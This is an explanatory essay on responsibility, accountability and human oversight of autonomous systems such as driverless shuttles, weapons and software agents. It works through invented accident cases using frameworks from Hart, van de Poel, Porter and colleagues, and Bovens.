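# Accountability, responsibility and human oversight in the use of autonomous systems

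## Three questions about autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Examples include driverless vehicles, some weapons, and software agents that carry out tasks for users. When one of these systems causes harm, people ask about responsibility (who had which duties, and who is at fault), accountability (who must explain the conduct, and to whom) and human oversight (who could have noticed and stepped in). Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and public administrators often use these words in different senses, and public argument after an accident tends to treat the three questions as one.

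The following accident is invented. Six driverless shuttles serve a bus route in a town. Their manufacturer also wrote the driving software, which should pull a shuttle over when visibility falls below eighty metres. An operating company runs the service under a permit from the transport regulator. The company can raise the eighty-metre limit but not lower it, and can suspend the service in bad weather. It has also decided to have one remote supervisor watch all six shuttles. The supervisor has a video feed and a stop button for each shuttle, but cannot steer. A shuttle that stops because of a fault stays where it is until the supervisor releases it. One November morning, fog settles on the route. The supervisor is talking to a passenger on a shuttle whose door has jammed. On another shuttle's feed, a cyclist comes out of the fog. About four seconds later that shuttle, braking too late, hits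 the cyclist and breaks their leg. No alarm has sounded in the control room. The software had estimated visibility at ninety metres, when it was nearer fifty.

Everyone in the story had duties. The manufacturer had to build a shuttle that could tell fog from clear air, the company had to staff the control room and watch the weather, the supervisor had to watch the feeds, and the regulator had to review the whole arrangement before granting the permit. It is harder to say which of them is at fault, because the supervisor was doing part of the job when the cyclist appeared on a screen the supervisor wasn't watching.

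Several parties may have to explain the collision, each to a particular person or body. The supervisor owes an explanation to the company, and the company owes one to the regulator as a condition of its permit. The manufacturer may have to explain its software to the company under their contract, and to a court if the cyclist sues. Parliament may question the regulator about a permit that allowed one person to watch six vehicles. None of this depends on a finding of fault, so even a company that did everything right has to report.

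The power to prevent a collision and the duty to do so can belong to different people. The supervisor had four seconds to prevent this one, the company had all morning, and the manufacturer had the years it spent developing the software. A passenger in the front seat might also have seen the cyclist and shouted, despite having no duty to watch the road.

### What makes a system autonomous

The definition above depends on whether a system selects actions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against "killer robots", uses the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. An automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars, follows a programmed sequence in a structured setting, whereas an autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. The US Navy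 described its Phalanx gun, which finds and fires at incoming missiles, as performing its functions "autonomously", while Human Rights Watch preferred to class such defences as automatic. Under the definition above, Phalanx is autonomous because it selects its targets.

Systems that only advise are at the other edge of the definition. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a hospital triage system that suggests diagnoses and tests to a clinician, who makes the final judgement. It describes the system as having "decision-support autonomy". The system falls outside the definition because it carries out none of its suggestions, but it would meet the definition if the hospital let it order the tests itself.

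Autonomy also has limits of place and weather. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed systems are reliable only within a bounded set of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. SAE (2021), an engineering body, includes such limits in its widely used levels of driving automation. The invented shuttle is at Level 4, which means that within its domain it does all the driving without human supervision and brings itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. It stays at Level 4 even if it misreads the fog, because the level reflects the manufacturer's design intention, not the shuttle's performance. According to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*, the 2021 revision added separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving. The person in the control room is not driving the shuttle remotely, because they cannot steer it.

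Official definitions draw the boundary elsewhere, and they disagree about whether a system under human supervision can be autonomous. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in a provision not yet in force in August 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Whether the shuttle qualifies would depend on whether watching six feeds counts as such monitoring. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on weapons, by contrast, included human-supervised weapons in its term "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Like the directive, the definition used here includes supervised systems, because otherwise one could not ask how well humans oversee autonomous systems.

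None of these definitions makes a machine autonomous in the moral sense, which means self-governing. Philosophers usually treat this kind of autonomy as a condition of being a moral agent. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Battaglia adds that autonomous agents in this sense can demand reasons from one another and can meet blame with a justification or with remorse. The capacity to operate unaided is a different property, so the fact that a shuttle drives itself does not show whether it can deserve blame. Battaglia also argues that no machine could have moral autonomy, however advanced the technology, but that is a much stronger claim and the distinction does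 not depend on it.

SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, so they do not govern themselves. It also argues on engineering grounds that a vehicle that depends on outside communication for important functions is better described as "cooperative". A shuttle that needs a control room to release it after a fault might well fit that description.

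### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a human's role in an autonomous system by its relation to a loop. Human Rights Watch classified robotic weapons this way. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

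The picture of a loop is easy to remember but rather vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. On an older scale of automation, a computer that acts if the human approves is one step away from a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. By the causal test, the two differ in kind, because the first computer does nothing if the human falls asleep, while the second goes ahead.

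The answer depends on which decision is meant, so it means little to say that a system "has a human in the loop" without naming the decision. The shuttle supervisor is on the loop while a shuttle is driving and in the loop when a stopped shuttle waits for release. Emergency braking is over before anyone could correct it, but Baum and Laux point out that a person who can adjust an autonomous car's braking thresholds beforehand still has a corrective influence, which they call anticipatory. By the same reasoning, the company manager who can raise the eighty-metre limit from a desk, well before the fog, is on the loop too. Someone who reads the shuttles' logs every Friday is also on the loop, but can correct only later trips.

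Being in or on the loop does not guarantee any influence either. C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx, gave its operator about half a second to override it, according to the military writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch cited. The organisation classed weapons with so little supervision as effectively out of the loop. Israel's Iron Dome had a human in the loop because it needed an operator's command to fire, but the operator had to decide almost instantly. A South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North also needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it had an automatic mode, so changing a setting would take the human out of the loop. Outside the military, the weak point is more often routine approval. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without looking, is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux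 therefore reserve "human oversight" for a prepared person in the corrective position, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has since adopted this usage.

The term "human in the loop" is vague partly because it comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human's job was to prevent unintended harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in the weapons debate, and to give feedback that could train the model further in machine learning. A person who supervises an AI agent today may have all three jobs at once.

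### How usage blurs the words

The meanings of "responsible" and "accountable" also overlap. Merriam-Webster's *Accountable* defines the word for younger readers as "responsible for giving an account", and gives "liable" as a legal meaning. The publisher's thesaurus treats accountable, responsible, answerable and liable as synonyms with different shades of meaning. There, "responsible" implies holding an office, duty or trust, while "accountable" suggests imminent retribution for failing in one. "Answerable" suggests a relation to a court or other authority, as when an intelligence agency is answerable to Congress. Few speakers keep to these distinctions, and a newspaper could call the shuttle company any of the four without a reader noticing the difference.

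Managers have their own way of distinguishing responsibility from accountability. Many organisations plan projects with a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In the University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix*, a guide for project managers, the responsible people do the work and the accountable person answers for its completion. Several people may share the work, but no task should have more than one accountable role. *Accountability and responsibility defined* (McGrath and Whitty, 2018) describes responsibility as the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability as the liability to ensure that someone does so.

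On such a chart, the task of stopping the shuttles in fog might have the supervisor as responsible, the company's operations manager as accountable, the manufacturer as consulted and the regulator as informed. This is a sensible way to divide work in advance, but it fits the aftermath of an accident badly. Once the cyclist is in hospital, the regulator can demand answers, and the chart has no column for that role. The University of Essex guide also expands the letter A as "Accountable/Approver", which could suggest that whoever signs off on a decision answers for it.

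Engineers use accountability in a further sense. When Farrell and colleagues call for it, they mean chiefly that people can trace an action to the component or process that produced it. Engineers can build this kind of accountability into a machine, and Farrell and colleagues list it among the qualities of a system, in a single entry with ethics and responsibility. They add that one must first identify the audience, which could be a regulator, a user, an injured third party or even another autonomous system. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on its principles for AI, warns that accountability, responsibility and liability have different meanings across cultures and languages.

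### The terms from here on

The terms below have fixed meanings from here on. "Accountability" needs the most care because it means different things in public administration and philosophy. Used without a qualifier, it has the administrative meaning. "Control" is nearly as ambiguous. SAE discourages its casual use, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority over the vehicle.

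| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to see to it that something happens or does not happen |
| Backward-looking responsibility | The standing of someone whom it is fitting to hold responsible for what has happened |
| Accountability | A relation in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum that can question, judge and bring about consequences |
| Forum | The person or body that can demand the account, such as a court, parliament, regulator or superior |
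| Moral accountability | The philosophers' sense: being fairly open to blame, resentment or sanction for what one did |
| Answerability | Being properly open to the demand to give one's reasons, whether or not one was at fault |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay, make repairs or undergo punishment, sometimes without fault |
| Control | The power to make a system or person behave as one intends |
| Human oversight | An assigned human role of setting limits for a system, watching it, intervening in it or reviewing it in order to reduce risk |
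| Overseer | The person or body with that role |

In the management chart, the "responsible" supervisor and the "accountable" manager both have forward-looking responsibilities. The manager's is to make sure that the supervisor's work gets done. The manager is accountable in the table's sense only if some forum can call on the manager to explain.

These distinctions matter because answering one question leaves the others open. Suppose an inquiry decides that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the sensor's error. Fault depends on what people knew and could have done, so there may be no one to blame. The company must still explain itself, because that duty depends on a regulator with the power to ask and on records that allow an answer. Or suppose the company gives a full and honest account within a week. The supervisor will still have six feeds and no alarm on the next foggy morning. Fewer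 shuttles per person, a warning when the cameras lose range, or a higher visibility limit would help. Even if the company makes all those changes, the cyclist may still have a claim for compensation for the broken leg.

Confusing the questions can lead to fixing the wrong part of the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a human reviewer who approved three hundred of a software agent's proposals a day. Under EU and Indian data protection law, it argues, accountability stays with the organisation in charge of the personal data, no matter who clicked "approve". The organisation has to provide the reviewer as a safeguard, and approvals at that rate are evidence that the safeguard was badly designed. The fix belongs earlier in the process, where the agent relied on a personal attribute it had only inferred. It is unknown how a court would divide responsibility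 between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviewed the agent's proposals, because none has yet had to do so.

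## Responsibility: duties, causes, blame and liability

In 1967 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted the uses of the word "responsible" into a few main senses, and most later lists build on his. He began with a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and lost the ship and the people on it. Some wondered whether he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. The captain said the winter storms were responsible for the loss. A criminal court still convicted him of negligence, and a civil court found him liable for the lost lives and property. He was also morally responsible for the deaths.

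Hart found four senses of "responsibility" in this story. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, which the captain would have had even if the voyage had gone well. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Both a storm and a captain can be causes of the same shipwreck, so the captain's remark about the weather may be true and still not excuse him. Liability-responsibility connects a person with punishment, compensation or blame for what happened. Capacity-responsibility, which the doctors had to assess, is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to reason about it and to act accordingly. It comes in degrees, which is why lawyers can speak of "diminished" responsibility.

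Liability-responsibility differs slightly from liability. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) explains that, for Hart, a person with liability-responsibility meets some of the conditions for punishment or blame, mostly psychological ones, assuming the remaining conditions hold. We can therefore say that a captain was responsible for a shipwreck without deciding what, if anything, should happen to him.

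### Duties before, blame after

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, divides responsibility by the direction in which it looks. He gives two formulas:

- A is forward-looking responsible for X to B when A owes it to B to see to it that X.
- A is backward-looking responsible for X to B when it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X.

X can be a task, an action, an outcome or an area of authority. The formulas include B because a person can owe different duties to different people, and these duties can conflict. For example, a captain may owe the passengers a safe crossing and the shipowner a punctual one.

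Whether responsibility is forward-looking or backward-looking depends on the standpoint taken, not on the date of the event. As van de Poel and Sand (2023) point out in *Responsibility beyond Control*, one can ask today whether someone would be to blame if an accident happened next year. That question is backward-looking because it treats the accident as something nobody can change any more.

The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel follows, expects a person responsible for seeing to it that X to make sure that some process will bring X about, check from time to time that it still works, and change it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. If X happens without these efforts, the person has not seen to it that X. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and arrange regular inspections.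 If a storm or a terrorist attack then kills passengers, the director may still have fulfilled the responsibility. The director can delegate some of the supervision, but van de Poel argues that nobody can delegate all of it, because someone must still supervise the supervisors.

Van de Poel distinguishes five main varieties of responsibility. The two forward-looking varieties are obligation, which the first formula describes, and virtue, the character of a person who takes obligations seriously. Hart's captain lacked this virtue, since the story also describes him as irresponsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have paid very little attention to responsibility as a virtue, although one of the word's original uses was in calls for "responsible government". The three backward-looking varieties are accountability, blameworthiness and liability. Van de Poel uses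 "accountability" to mean an obligation to account for what happened. This obligation requires no court or regulator, so it is closer to answerability than to accountability before a forum. He uses "liability" to mean an obligation to put things right, for instance by repair or compensation.

Writers often quote van de Poel's conditions for blame incompletely. His original account, from 2011, has three conditions for reasonably requiring someone to account for a harm: the person must have the capacities of a moral agent, have a causal connection with the harm, and have done something wrong. A person who meets all three may still not be blameworthy, because they may have a good excuse. The classic excuses, which Aristotle already discussed, are ignorance and compulsion. For example, a captain who runs aground with a hijacker's gun to his head meets the three conditions but acts under compulsion.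 In later work, van de Poel and colleagues turned these excuses into two further conditions, knowledge and freedom, making five conditions for blameworthiness.

What counts as causation also depends on the kind of wrong. An officer who broke a specific rule, such as one against leaving port with the bow doors open, has to account for a sinking only if the breach caused it. But if a manager was responsible for preventing sinkings in general and neglected to supervise, Van de Poel thinks the neglect and the sinking are enough to require an explanation, without proof that better supervision would have saved the ship. This is hard on a manager whose neglect made no difference. However, it settles only who has to explain, and it is often impossible to establish what would have happened under a more careful manager.

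The varieties of responsibility also require different degrees of control. According to van de Poel and Sand, blame requires that the action came from the person's own way of responding to reasons, and that the outcome depended on the action in the right way, though they admit that nobody has yet specified exactly what that way is. A demand for an explanation requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. If someone slaps you in the middle of a conversation, it is fair to ask why. They may have a condition that causes sudden seizures, in which case they are not to blame, but the question was still fair. If the slap has hurt you badly, they should still help you and perhaps call a doctor, which requires control over the remedy now, even if they had none over the slap. Hart, however, held that people are morally liable only for what they are to blame for, while Tony Honoré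 thought that causing the harm could sometimes be enough.

### Active responsibility in engineering

Some writers call forward-looking responsibility "active responsibility". In engineering, it includes looking for possible harms before an accident reveals them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that developers of AI systems must do this even more carefully than other designers, because they hand decisions over to a technology and often cannot predict what those decisions will be.

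An employer or a law can assign some of this work, but other parts get done only because someone takes them on. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman who worries about traffic safety in her neighbourhood. She has no power over speed limits or traffic lights, so it would be unreasonable for others to make the safety of the streets her responsibility. She can still take on that responsibility by organising the neighbours or running for the city council. People usually have control before they become responsible, but she accepts responsibility first and then has to acquire control. Van de Poel and Sand consider this reasonable if she has good grounds to believe she can acquire it.

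They regard such commitments as usually praiseworthy and beyond what morality requires. A commitment can also be a mistake, since the new obligations it creates may conflict with existing ones. Sometimes it is obligatory, and they mention three considerations: how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has unique abilities to address it, and how closely the person is connected with it. All three might well apply to an engineer who notices a dangerous fault in a colleague's component, even if the component is outside the engineer's job description.

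People can also take blame on themselves. In a television documentary about the Twin Towers, the structural engineer Leslie Robertson asked himself whether he felt guilty about their collapse. Van de Poel noticed that Robertson began to nod as he asked, although his spoken answer was different. On one reading, Robertson was taking the blame while denying that others could properly blame him.

### A collision between two ships

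Van de Poel's formulas connect one person with one outcome, but an accident with an autonomous system usually involves many people and events. To keep track of them, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, vary each part of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, action or omission by a human or an institution, an equivalent output or omission by an AI system, or a consequence such as an injury. They give "responsible" four senses, adapted from Hart: causal, role, legal liability and moral. They leave out Hart's capacity sense because they assume that the people involved have capacity.

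Each sense of responsibility has its own test. An actor is causally responsible for a result if it is one of its causes. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case that shows why this is better than asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and any two of the three amounts would be enough to poison it. The lake would still have been poisoned if any one of them had held back, so on the simpler test none of them poisoned it. On the NESS test all three did, because each person's amount is a necessary part of a pair that would have been enough.

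Role-responsibility covers tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Porter and colleagues say a well-assigned role should be clear, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the available support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. A driver's role is not achievable if it requires taking over from an automated car in an instant. On legal liability, they concentrate on negligence, which requires that the actor owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of the duty. Moral responsibility requires that the actor was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of a general standard of care and respect for others.

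Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks. It cannot have legal duties or be liable, because no legal system recognises it as a person. They also think it cannot have moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently.

The main example is an invented collision. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is heading for a ship with a crew. Before the operator can change course, the connection fails and the cargo ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the poorly maintained camera lenses. The collision-avoidance software can classify obstacles when one of its sensors is impaired, but these images are too poor, and it does not identify the other ship in time. The crew of that ship expect the cargo ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. Their tracking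 system shows its position, course and speed, but not what it will do next. By the time they realise it is not going to turn, it is too late to get out of the way. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

Porter and colleagues first choose an occurrence to analyse, the fatal collision, and leave the fuel spill aside to keep the model manageable. They then trace the collision's causes along two paths, without ranking the causes. On one path, the loss of connection led to the operator's failure to send a signal. On the other, the dirty cameras and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the software was safe to use contributed to the software's failure to recognise and avoid the ship.

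The next step is to add roles. Porter and colleagues assume that six parties had legal duties to prevent something in the chain of events: the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, its manufacturer, the maker of the sensors and the company that developed the software. The software itself had a task but no legal duty. A classifier that has learned from examples will sometimes fail on unusual ones, so it is hard to say when its engineers have done enough to make it safe. Regulators may also have a duty to say how much uncertainty is acceptable.

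To find out who is liable, one checks each party's duties for a breach. The owner may have neglected the cameras, the manufacturer may have given poor instructions for their maintenance, and the sensor maker may not have considered salt water. Tracing the software's failure to a particular party's mistake could be extremely complicated, so a claimant may prefer to sue over the cameras. Porter and colleagues suppose that a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. Civil liability can thus depend heavily on what a claimant can prove, and the party that pays need not be the one most at fault. Prosecutors might also bring manslaughter charges for a gross breach of duty. Under British shipping regulations, the owner could be guilty of an offence simply because the ship broke the collision rules, unless the owner had taken all reasonable precautions.

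Moral responsibility comes last, although Porter and colleagues see no need for this order. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send the signal, because there was no connection. But the operator could perhaps have warned the other ship, and Porter and colleagues add this separate omission to the model as a possible ground for blame. The owner could have had the cameras maintained and could probably have foreseen the danger. The manufacturer could have decided that the software was not ready, but it is less clear whether it could have foreseen a fatal failure. Several parties may therefore deserve blame for the same deaths.

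The results depend on the six legal duties assumed in the model, and in a real case the lawyers would argue about whether those duties existed. Porter and colleagues also leave out the person to whom an actor is responsible, whom van de Poel's formulas include. Still, the method handles the operator well, because it separates findings that a single verdict on whether the operator "was responsible" would hide. The operator had a duty and a causal role, has a complete excuse for one omission, and may have none for the other.

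### Which senses can stand alone

People can have a duty to prevent harm and deserve no blame when it happens, like the transport director after the storm. This is compatible with the claim in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that moral responsibility always accompanies role responsibility. The claim is only that people with a duty are candidates for disapproval if they neglect it and for praise if they fulfil it. The director is such a candidate, but an inquiry may find nothing to disapprove of.

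A person can also be blamed without having had an assigned duty. Blame requires a norm that applied to the person, but it can be a norm that applies to everybody. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes two versions of a case in which a scientist's glass tube breaks and releases a poison that kills several colleagues. In one version, she stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, so she is a cause of the deaths but not morally responsible for them. In the other, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, and she is to blame whatever her job duties were. Similarly, a shuttle passenger who saw the cyclist in the fog and kept quiet might deserve some blame, even with no duty to watch the road.

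A party can be liable without being at fault, and sometimes without having caused the harm. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility and a legal duty as necessary conditions of liability, which is right for negligence but not for every kind of liability. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having been negligent, and an insurer may have to pay for storm damage that it did nothing to cause. Gardner distinguishes these cases. The employer bears the consequences of a wrong that someone else committed. The insurer is liable even though nobody did anything wrong, so Gardner treats its liability as a role-responsibility, because paying is what the insurer has undertaken to do.

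Blame is harder to separate from causation. Someone who orders a killing is to blame despite not carrying it out, but the order helped cause the death. Omissions are less straightforward. The ship's operator can be to blame for the missing warning only if failing to act can count as a cause, as the NESS test allows, or if a weaker connection is enough, as van de Poel suggests for people with a general responsibility to prevent a harm.

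### One concept or several

Hart thought the senses of "responsible" were connected, but that one could understand each separately. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg made his own list of ten or eleven senses in the 1960s. Unlike Hart, he considered one group of them essential to understanding the rest. Gardner thinks Feinberg could have reduced his list to four or five.

A good argument for distinguishing several concepts of responsibility is that the same sentence can be true in one sense and false in another, as when we say that the scientist with the fly in her eye is responsible for the deaths. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* separates six concepts and explains how they relate, partly to identify where disputes about responsibility come from. Two people who disagree about the scientist may agree on all the facts but be using different concepts. Separating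 the concepts also lets investigators look for causes without accusing anyone. NHS England advised investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it strongly with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reply that being a cause is only one of several conditions for blame or liability.

The case for a single underlying concept starts from the idea of responding. Gardner calls the ability to explain oneself as a rational being "basic responsibility". People can explain themselves by offering a justification (there was good reason to do it) or an excuse (there was good reason to be, say, so frightened that one did it). Even a bad explanation counts if it appeals to reasons. If A hits B, and B falls and knocks C over, B has no reasons to give for the fall and, in Gardner's words, "might as well have been a fridge". But if B could have spared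 C while falling, for example by shouting a warning, one can ask B why they didn't. The remote operator is in much the same position and may have a good deal to explain about the missing warning, though not about the lost signal.

Gardner argues that the backward-looking kinds of responsibility depend on this ability. Only someone who can be guided by norms can do wrong, and often the first thing a wrongdoer owes is an explanation. For Hart, the ability mattered morally because people now treat it as a condition of blame. Gardner thinks this explanation is incomplete. Holding people responsible also acknowledges that they can answer for themselves, so they have reason to claim responsibility as well as to avoid it. He draws here on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who complained that traditional accounts focused too much on blame, when in ordinary life people mostly ask who did something in order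 to find out why.

This is a good account of why blame, excuses and explanations belong together, but it does not make responsibility a single concept, and Gardner does not claim that it does. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck in the causal sense, though it cannot explain itself. Liability is also different in kind, because authorities can create it. To "hold" someone responsible can mean concluding that they are responsible or making them so, and Gardner observes that only the first is possible with basic responsibility. A legislature could make shipowners pay for every collision from next year, but it could not give a baby the ability to explain itself, and a law that assumed the baby had that ability would be based on a fiction.

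## Accountability: answering to others for what was done

Gardner's basic responsibility is an ability that a person has whether or not anyone wants an explanation. Accountability also requires somebody who is entitled to ask for one. The English word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I ordered everyone who held property in England to give a count of it, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that subjects used to account to their sovereign, but citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

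### The actor and the forum

Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to find out whether a given official or organisation is accountable at all. His definition has seven elements:

1. An actor has a relationship with a forum.
2. The actor is under an obligation
3. to give explanations and justifications
4. of its own conduct.
5. The forum is able to ask questions
6. and to judge the conduct,
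7. and there may be consequences for the actor.

Actors and forums can be individuals or organisations. Sometimes the forum has delegated power to the actor, as a parliament does to a minister, but a court is a forum for defendants without having delegated any power to them. The obligation can be formal, such as a duty to testify, or informal, such as the pressure to hold a press conference.

The process usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then debates the account with the actor and passes judgment. After the collision in the fog, the shuttle company would send the regulator its visibility readings, and the regulator would ask why one person was watching six feeds, then renew, change or suspend the permit. All this happens after the event, but people who expect to face questions often change their conduct in advance. In some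 countries ministers even have to justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels.

Transparency alone does not amount to accountability. If the shuttle company published all its logs online, anyone could read them, but nobody would have to, and the company would not have to reply to readers. Bovens regards openness as a precondition for accountability because it gives forums the information they need. He also does not count consultation as accountability. Residents who comment on a bus route before it opens are contributing to a decision, and nobody is yet justifying anything to them. Publication can still create a weak form of accountability. British and Dutch inspectors put their reports on individual schools online, and although there was little evidence that parents acted on them, head teachers increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves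 in public.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible sanctions. Some think the actor need only report, give reasons and debate them. Bovens replies that the possibility of sanctions, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are good at obtaining redress, and partly because forums also reward people. The consequences may come from a different body, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. They may also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to appear in court after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and the bad publicity alone ruined her public image and career.

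The last element is easy to satisfy because consequences are defined so broadly. If embarrassment in front of television cameras is enough, almost any explanation that the public notices will do. But a company would not meet this requirement by sending accident reports to an office that can neither act on them nor show them to anyone else.

Later writers have questioned how well the model fits practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that the three stages need not go together. An actor may give a detailed account that nobody debates, or face a severe penalty after saying little. Officials sometimes give accounts voluntarily because they want feedback. Formal powers are also a poor guide to what a forum achieves. A parliament with extensive powers may be ineffective if it lacks the will or expertise to use them. Journalists can end a career without any formal powers.

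Elections are also an awkward case of accountability. In *Public Accountability*, an introduction to a handbook on the subject, Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014) note that politicians and voters in large democracies have almost no opportunity to talk to each other. Political scientists therefore tend to equate accountability with the power to punish, which leaves out most of the explaining that accountability involves.

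The definition also does not specify who is entitled to act as a forum. Bovens and his co-authors take two grounds for this entitlement from the political scientist Richard Mulgan. The first is ownership, as when citizens demand answers from representatives who exercise power on their behalf. The second is that the actor has affected someone's rights or interests. A town council that pays for the shuttles could rely on the first ground, and the injured cyclist could rely on the second. The second is easier to dispute because the affected person must show that the actor caused the harm.

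### Many eyes and many hands

Bovens lists five kinds of forum and says there may be more. He was writing about public bodies, but the 2014 handbook extends public accountability to private organisations that receive public money or exercise public privileges. The questions below apply his list to the invented collision.

| Kind of accountability | Typical forums | A question after the collision |
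|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliaments, parties, voters, the media | Why did the government allow permits with one supervisor for six vehicles? |
| Legal | Courts | Did the company breach a legal duty to the cyclist? |
| Administrative | Inspectors, auditors, ombudsmen | Did the company comply with its permit? |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Did the engineers test the software as competent engineers should? |
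| Social | Interest groups, customers, charities | What will the company tell the town's cyclists? |

Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards. Social accountability is the most doubtful, because a forum such as a customers' panel often has no power to judge or to bring about consequences, and it may be unclear who belongs to it.

An actor with several forums has what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different standards, so a court might find that the company was not negligent while a parliamentary committee finds its staffing unacceptable. Adding forums does not necessarily improve conduct. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, reports a concern among scholars that officials under constant scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at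 their work. A shuttle company could likewise learn to write excellent incident reports without preventing further incidents.

Forums have the opposite difficulty, the problem of many hands, because outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. Decisions pass through several committees, new members adopt rules they did not make, and people leave before the results of their decisions appear. Bovens calls the result a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The rule that one person should watch six shuttles could easily have such a history. It might have begun as a temporary arrangement in a trial with two vehicles, and nobody ever reviewed it.

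Corporate and hierarchical accountability are two of the four strategies Bovens describes for choosing whom to call to account. With corporate accountability, the forum calls the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, and does not have to identify individuals. With hierarchical accountability, the person at the top answers to the outside world for everyone, then questions their subordinates, who question their own. Ministers answer to parliament in this way.

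Collective accountability makes any member answerable for the whole organisation's conduct, simply because they belong to it. Bovens thinks this suits only small bodies of equals, such as some cabinets. In the fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collective accountability would have treated a statistician who only processed data the same as a director who ordered secret accounts to be opened. With individual accountability, the forum judges each person by what they did, as medical tribunals judge doctors. Bovens considers this by far the best strategy morally, but it also requires the most information about who did what, which the problem of many hands makes hard to obtain.

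All four strategies assume that the people involved belong to one organisation. In the shuttle case they do not, and the permit may give the regulator no power over the people who wrote the software. The company would then have to get their explanation and pass it on to the regulator.

### A word with too many uses

People also use "accountable" as a word of praise. Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, the relation between an actor and a forum, from accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act in an open, fair and responsive way. He finds the virtue sense especially common in American usage, and the mechanism sense in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. The Syria Accountability Act, which the US Congress passed in 2003, aimed to end Syria's support for terrorism and its presence in Lebanon, among other things, but set up no procedure for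 anyone to give an account.

A "lack of accountability" can therefore mean two things. When accountability is understood as a virtue, the phrase means bad conduct, such as secrecy or indifference to complaints. When it is understood as a mechanism, the phrase means that no forum can call the actor to account, however well the actor behaves. A careful and honest shuttle company with no regulator could have the virtue without the mechanism, and the reverse would be true of a careless company that a regulator questioned every month. Bovens finds both concepts useful but doubts that there could be a general standard for the virtue, because people expect different conduct from, say, a politician and a civil servant.

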